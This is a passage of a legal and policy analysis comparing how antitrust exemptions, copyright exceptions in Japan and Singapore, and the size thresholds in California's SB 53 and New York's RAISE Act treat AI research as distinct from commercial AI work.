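Companies could also abuse a rule that denies safe harbor to competitors. A university might train a small free model on a chatbot's answers to find out whether distillation removes safeguards. The chatbot's developer could call the free model a competing product, especially if it became popular. To prevent this, a safe harbor could exclude only copying done mainly to compete, and let someone other than the developer decide whether that was the main aim.

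### The Latta amendment and sharing between labs

Labs may also want to share safety findings with each other, which can raise problems under American antitrust law. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Lawfare cites a joint pause in AI development as a hard case. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and have not discussed how to counter it.

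On 18 June 2026, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed an antitrust exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026) would let companies and other private bodies exchange information, staff and data about listed AI security risks, including weapons development, loss of human control over AI, and theft of models by hostile states. Companies could also coordinate a delay in developing or releasing AI if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission.

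The amendment concerns only antitrust claims, so it would not help an outsider whom a lab has banned or sued. An independent institute could benefit when it passes the same finding to several labs.

Participants would have to act in good faith and for an "exclusive purpose". The amendment defines that phrase to allow insubstantial use of the information for other purposes, even though it sounds as strict as the "sole purpose" in British copyright law. American charity law similarly tolerates an insubstantial amount of non-charitable activity. Anyone claiming the exemption would have to prove that they met the test. Recipients of information would also need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. A rule like this could help distinguish a rival's safety research from product work.

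A lab that does research and sells products could still find it hard to separate safety research from commercial use. If two labs exchange prompts that defeat their safeguards and each trains its next model on them, the models may become both safer and more attractive to customers. A court would have to decide whether the commercial benefit was a substantial separate use or just a consequence of better safety.

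The rules on coordinated delay are more open to abuse. The amendment bans price fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets, but only in the part about sharing information. Companies that agreed to postpone a release would have to rely on the exclusive purpose test, and their notice to the government would be secret. Leading labs could sincerely fear a new capability and also benefit from a pause that kept prices high. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect themselves from competition.

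Just Security's article, whose writers had helped develop the legislation, argues that the safeguards in a later version of the proposal make abuse highly unlikely. It notes that companies would carry the burden of proof and that the Justice Department could ask a court to stop them. These are real constraints, but the department would need to know a good deal about each lab's plans to tell a safety delay from a commercial one.

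That later version is a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Latta introduced on 23 July 2026 with eight cosponsors from both parties. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a companion bill, and Google endorsed the legislation in a statement published by Banks's office (2026).

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) changes two details of the amendment. Exclusive purpose now depends on the companies' action as a whole, rather than on how they used the information. The amendment would also have removed the exemption if the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission decided that the companies were not acting in good faith. Under the Senate bill, the government has to go to court, and the companies lose the exemption if they cannot prove their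 purpose or if their actions would probably increase AI security risks overall. Requiring a court decision gives companies more certainty, and researchers have a similar reason for not wanting AI companies to be the only judges of good faith.

Congress does not appear to have enacted any version of the exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reported that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Latta's separate bill went to the House Judiciary Committee.

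## Rules that do not ask whether the work is research or commerce

A lab that studies AI safety and sells the resulting model can rarely separate the two purposes. Some lawmakers have avoided the problem by basing rules on other criteria, such as how a developer uses a work or how much computing power goes into a model. Others would leave research unregulated and impose duties once someone turns it into a product.

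### Japan's non-enjoyment rule

Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work if their purpose is not to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to help others enjoy them. *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes* explains that this widely permits text and data mining, even for commercial purposes. A company can copy ten thousand novels to train a model without a licence or a research purpose, because it is not reading them. Texaco's scientists would probably have failed this test, because they copied articles to read them.

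WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* applies the article to the learning phase of generative AI, which commentators usually treat separately from the generation phase. A chatbot's answer can therefore infringe copyright even if the training did not.

The article gives copyright owners no opt-out and does not mention lawful access, but it excludes uses that would unreasonably harm their interests. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis. American judges had a similar concern about journals and laboratory equipment made for researchers.

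The Agency also thinks a developer can have two purposes at once. If a company trains an image generator to reproduce the creative expression of particular pictures, one of its purposes is enjoyment, and it cannot rely on the article. The company could try to avoid this by describing the training as ordinary analysis, but its choice of pictures and its advertising might reveal the second purpose. An outsider can check these more easily than whether a project was really research.

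### Singapore's exception for computational data analysis

Until 1998, Singapore's fair dealing defence for research excluded industrial research and most research by companies. Singapore Academy of Law's *Reform of the Computational Data Analysis Exception 2025* (2026) explains that lawmakers removed the exclusion so that commercial researchers could use the defence if their copying was fair.

Section 244 of the Copyright Act 2021 goes further. It lets anyone copy works for computational data analysis, whether or not they hope to make money. This includes extracting information from a work and using the work as an example to improve a computer program, as when a developer trains software to recognise images. There are five conditions:

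- The person must make the copy for computational data analysis, or to prepare the work for it.
- They must not use the copy for anything else.
- They can give copies to others only to verify the results, or for collaborative research or study related to the purpose of the analysis.
- They must have lawful access to the work. A minister told Parliament that getting round a paywall would not count.
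- The source must not itself be an infringing copy, with an exception for people who do not know that it is.

Copyright owners in Singapore cannot use contracts to avoid the exception. Section 187, which Legal Wires quotes, voids any term that "directly or indirectly" restricts it. Singapore therefore gives companies a freedom that the EU reserves for research organisations and cultural institutions. Hugh Stephens Blog's *Singapore Inhibits Rightsholders Ability to Use Contracts* objects that owners cannot stop AI developers from taking their content for commercial gain. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, also thought it unwise to restrict licensing, because AI had developed while owners were largely free to license their content.

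Owners can still charge for access. The Academy recommends that access obtained by breaching a contract should not count as lawful, unless section 187 voids the breached term. A publisher could then object to a company that lied to get a student subscription, but not to a paying subscriber who mined the articles.

The condition on sharing copies is easier to exploit. A university with expensive subscriptions could pass copies to a company and describe the company's product work as a joint study. The Academy accepts that collaboration on generative AI can cross organisational boundaries, and the exception has no non-commercial condition that would prevent this. Yet a small research team cannot send its copies to a contractor for analysis, which the Academy recommends allowing.

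The minister also told Parliament that computational analysis treats works as data points and does not use their expressive nature. The Academy finds no such limit in the statute, and points out that a program analysing a novel may have to examine word choice and word order, which are part of how an author expresses ideas. On this reading, a company could train a model to imitate one illustrator, though the Japanese rule might not allow it. The illustrator could still sue if the model produced pictures too similar to the illustrator's existing ones.

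### Thresholds of size

Two American laws on the risks of advanced AI set their requirements mostly by the size of the model and its developer. Under California's SB 53, developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a general-purpose model must publish a report when they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of companies they control or that control them, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text.

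New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. The governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53 but also changed how it treats universities. The table compares SB 53 with AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) and the amended text from the New York State Senate.

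| | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; some distilled models | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the most duties | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates | Over $100 million spent on computing for such models | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates |
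| Universities | No exemption | Accredited universities anywhere, for academic research | Accredited universities in New York State, for academic research |
| Model transferred to a company | No special rule | The company becomes the responsible developer if it gets all the rights | No equivalent rule |

Whether a law applies based on revenue or spending matters to young companies. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that a spending threshold covers more developers, because most do not yet have significant revenue. California's lawmakers similarly narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

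For now, the thresholds protect academics more than the exemptions do. A university model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens, would need almost 600 times as much computing to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. But if a large private university did reach it, the revenue threshold might not protect it, since a university with a hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that California has no academic exemption. New York also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to researchers in the state.

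### When a university sells a large model

Suppose a university in New York trains a model for academic research that exceeds the RAISE Act's threshold, then sells it to a company. Under the first version of the Act, the company would have become the responsible developer if it received full intellectual property rights and the university kept none. The company would then have needed a safety protocol before releasing or using the model.

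That transfer rule had a gap. Universities often license their inventions instead of selling them, or keep the right to use them in research. If a university kept even this research right, the rule would not have applied, and the company could have used the model without becoming its responsible developer.

The amended act defines a developer as someone who trained or started training the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act does not cover companies that only use, license or host other people's models. The buyer could therefore sell access to the university's model without taking on the developer's duties.

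The university might have duties instead, because the exemption applies only "to the extent" that it is doing academic research. Selling a model to a company is hard to describe as research, and it also counts as deployment, since the university makes the model available to someone else. The university would then have to publish a report when it sold the model, but it would have little control over what the company did next.

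The law is less clear if the company trains the model further. The act counts the original training when determining whether a model is large enough to be covered, but defines a developer by the computing power that "the person has used". A company that added a small amount of training could argue that it had not used enough computing power to be a developer. New York could close this gap by making anyone who sells access to a covered model responsible for it, regardless of who trained it or what rights the seller kept.

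Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. The state would therefore learn when a large developer sells a model, but this requirement does not clearly make the buyer a large developer.

### Ways around the thresholds

A company could fund a legally independent charity that trains a large model. The company's revenue would count toward making the charity a large developer only if the company controlled the charity or both were under common control. The charity would still have to publish a report when it released the model, but it might avoid the duties for large developers and New York's penalties, which apply only to large developers. Under an early New York State Senate draft of the RAISE Act, courts would have had to look past corporate structures that affiliated companies had designed to avoid liability. Lawmakers dropped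 this provision from the version they passed, and it would not have covered an unaffiliated donor.

The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended act does not cover them separately, so a capable distilled model could fall outside the act if it took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

Purpose still matters in one part of both SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the definition of deployment. Giving a model to outsiders does not count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could describe a long trial with paying customers as an evaluation, but this would be hard to defend if the customers were using the model for their ordinary work.

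From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state's definitions, taking into account how easily outsiders can check whether a developer is covered. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has enacted its own law on the most advanced models.

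Congress may limit these laws. UIDP, which brings universities and companies together, describes a federal discussion draft that would override state laws on model development for three years. States could still regulate how people deploy and use AI, so the step from development to release would matter even more.

### Duties that begin when research becomes a product

The EU AI Act already delays most duties until a system leaves development. Copyright law could similarly let anyone copy works for research and impose a duty on whoever sells the result. CREATe's proposal to the British government would require licences when the result is sold.

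Requiring licences could give copyright owners a great deal of power, because by the time a developer wants to sell a model, it has already paid for training and cannot easily remove one author's books. An owner could demand a high price or refuse. Developers might respond by negotiating before training, which would help owners but remove much of the benefit for researchers. Rosati expects licensing to become unavoidable, even for training that began as research.

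A right to payment would avoid the risk that rightsholders refuse permission. In 2023, the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben proposed that providers of generative AI pay a levy, which collecting societies would use to support human authors. Because the levy concerns systems that can replace authors' work, it need not apply to a model that stays in a laboratory. In 2024, GEMA proposed a licence under which providers of music generators would pay 30% of their net income.

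Sharing such payments among individual owners would be difficult. If an image generator earned $100 million and its provider paid 30% of that to the owners of the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION's dataset, each picture would bring in about half a cent. A fund for artists would be more practical, but it would not pay them according to how much their work contributed.

A use can deserve permission and still require payment, even when the user is not a business. Japanese Law Translation's *Copyright Act* (1970) already contains compensation schemes for private recordings and for material that libraries and teachers transmit, but it has none for uses under Article 30-4.

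Any such duty depends on knowing which works the developer used. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the TRAIN Act, an American bill that would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to find out whether their works were used to train a model. Another bill would let musicians negotiate licences with AI companies as a group without breaking antitrust law. Neither bill had advanced past introduction by August 2026, and neither would impose duties that begin when a model is sold. A simpler rule would require a developer to publish its sources before selling a model trained under a research exemption.

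A company could avoid a duty tied to sale by using the model only in its own work or giving it away. The rule would therefore have to cover commercial use as well as sale, and apply to the commercial user. If a charity released a model for free and a company built a paid service on it, only the company would have to pay. This would address much of the complaint about data laundering, provided that records of the training data stayed with the model, which they often do not at present.

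### Stricter conditions for research bodies

Lawmakers could also keep the status test and make it harder to exploit. EU copyright law does not require research organisations to register or name their funders, although the Digital Services Act requires researchers who request platform data to disclose their funding.

Rules for AI auditors offer a possible model. A California law will require auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A New York State Senate bill would base accreditation partly on a verifier's ability to handle conflicts of interest, and would let the state revoke accreditation.

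A register of research bodies could list each large donor, including donors of computing power, and any rights the donor has to the results. This might have given Kneschke better evidence of LAION's ties to companies, but it would not show whether a donor had suggested the project in conversation.

A ban on preferential access would be stricter than current EU law, where such access matters only if the company also has decisive influence. It would stop a sponsor from seeing a dataset months before its competitors, but it would also affect ordinary university partnerships. An exception for short delays to file patents, like the one American tax officials accepted in 1976, would reduce the effect on those partnerships.

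Even a complete ban would not stop a company from paying for a public dataset that only it had enough computing power to use.

### Two of the test cases under each rule

The rules have different effects on a charity that builds datasets with company money and on a nonprofit that controls a company selling models.

| Rule | Charity with company money | Nonprofit that controls a company |
|---|---|---|
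| Japan's non-enjoyment rule | The charity and its donors may all copy works for analysis | The company may train models, whatever its parent's mission |
| Singapore's exception | Donors can make their own copies but can get the charity's only for verification or joint research | The company needs lawful access to the works |
| Size thresholds | No duties if it only builds datasets | Duties depend on the model's size and the group's combined revenue |
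| Payment on commercial use | A donor pays when it sells a model trained on the data | The company pays, even if all its profits go to the nonprofit |
| Stricter status rules | It can qualify if it discloses its donors and gives them no early access | The company does not qualify; the nonprofit might for its own projects |

The size thresholds work particularly well against a group that moves its training into a nonprofit affiliate. Because the thresholds count affiliates' revenue, the nonprofit would count as a large developer even if it earned nothing itself. They work less well for a charity funded by donors, because the donors usually do not control it and so their revenue would not be included.

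Small researchers gain most from the rules in Japan and Singapore. An independent scientist has the same right to copy as a university or a large company, and need not prove a non-commercial purpose. Large developers gain too, and they can copy far more works because they have more computing power. Copyright owners cannot refuse the copying and are not paid for the analysis, although in Singapore they can charge for access.

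The size thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare small researchers from writing safety reports, but they do not help copyright owners because neither law regulates copying. Stricter rules on research status would help owners challenge a research body that was really working for a company. Universities could probably handle the paperwork, but a volunteer association might not be able to, and an independent scientist could lose the exemption altogether.

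A rule requiring payment on commercial use would suit copyright owners better than the other rules. It also fits labs that do research and sell products, because nobody has to decide what the original purpose was. A student could train a model for a thesis without paying, but if the student later founded a company, the unknown bill might make investors hesitate. Charging a fixed percentage of income, with no payment due below a minimum, would make that cost easier to predict.
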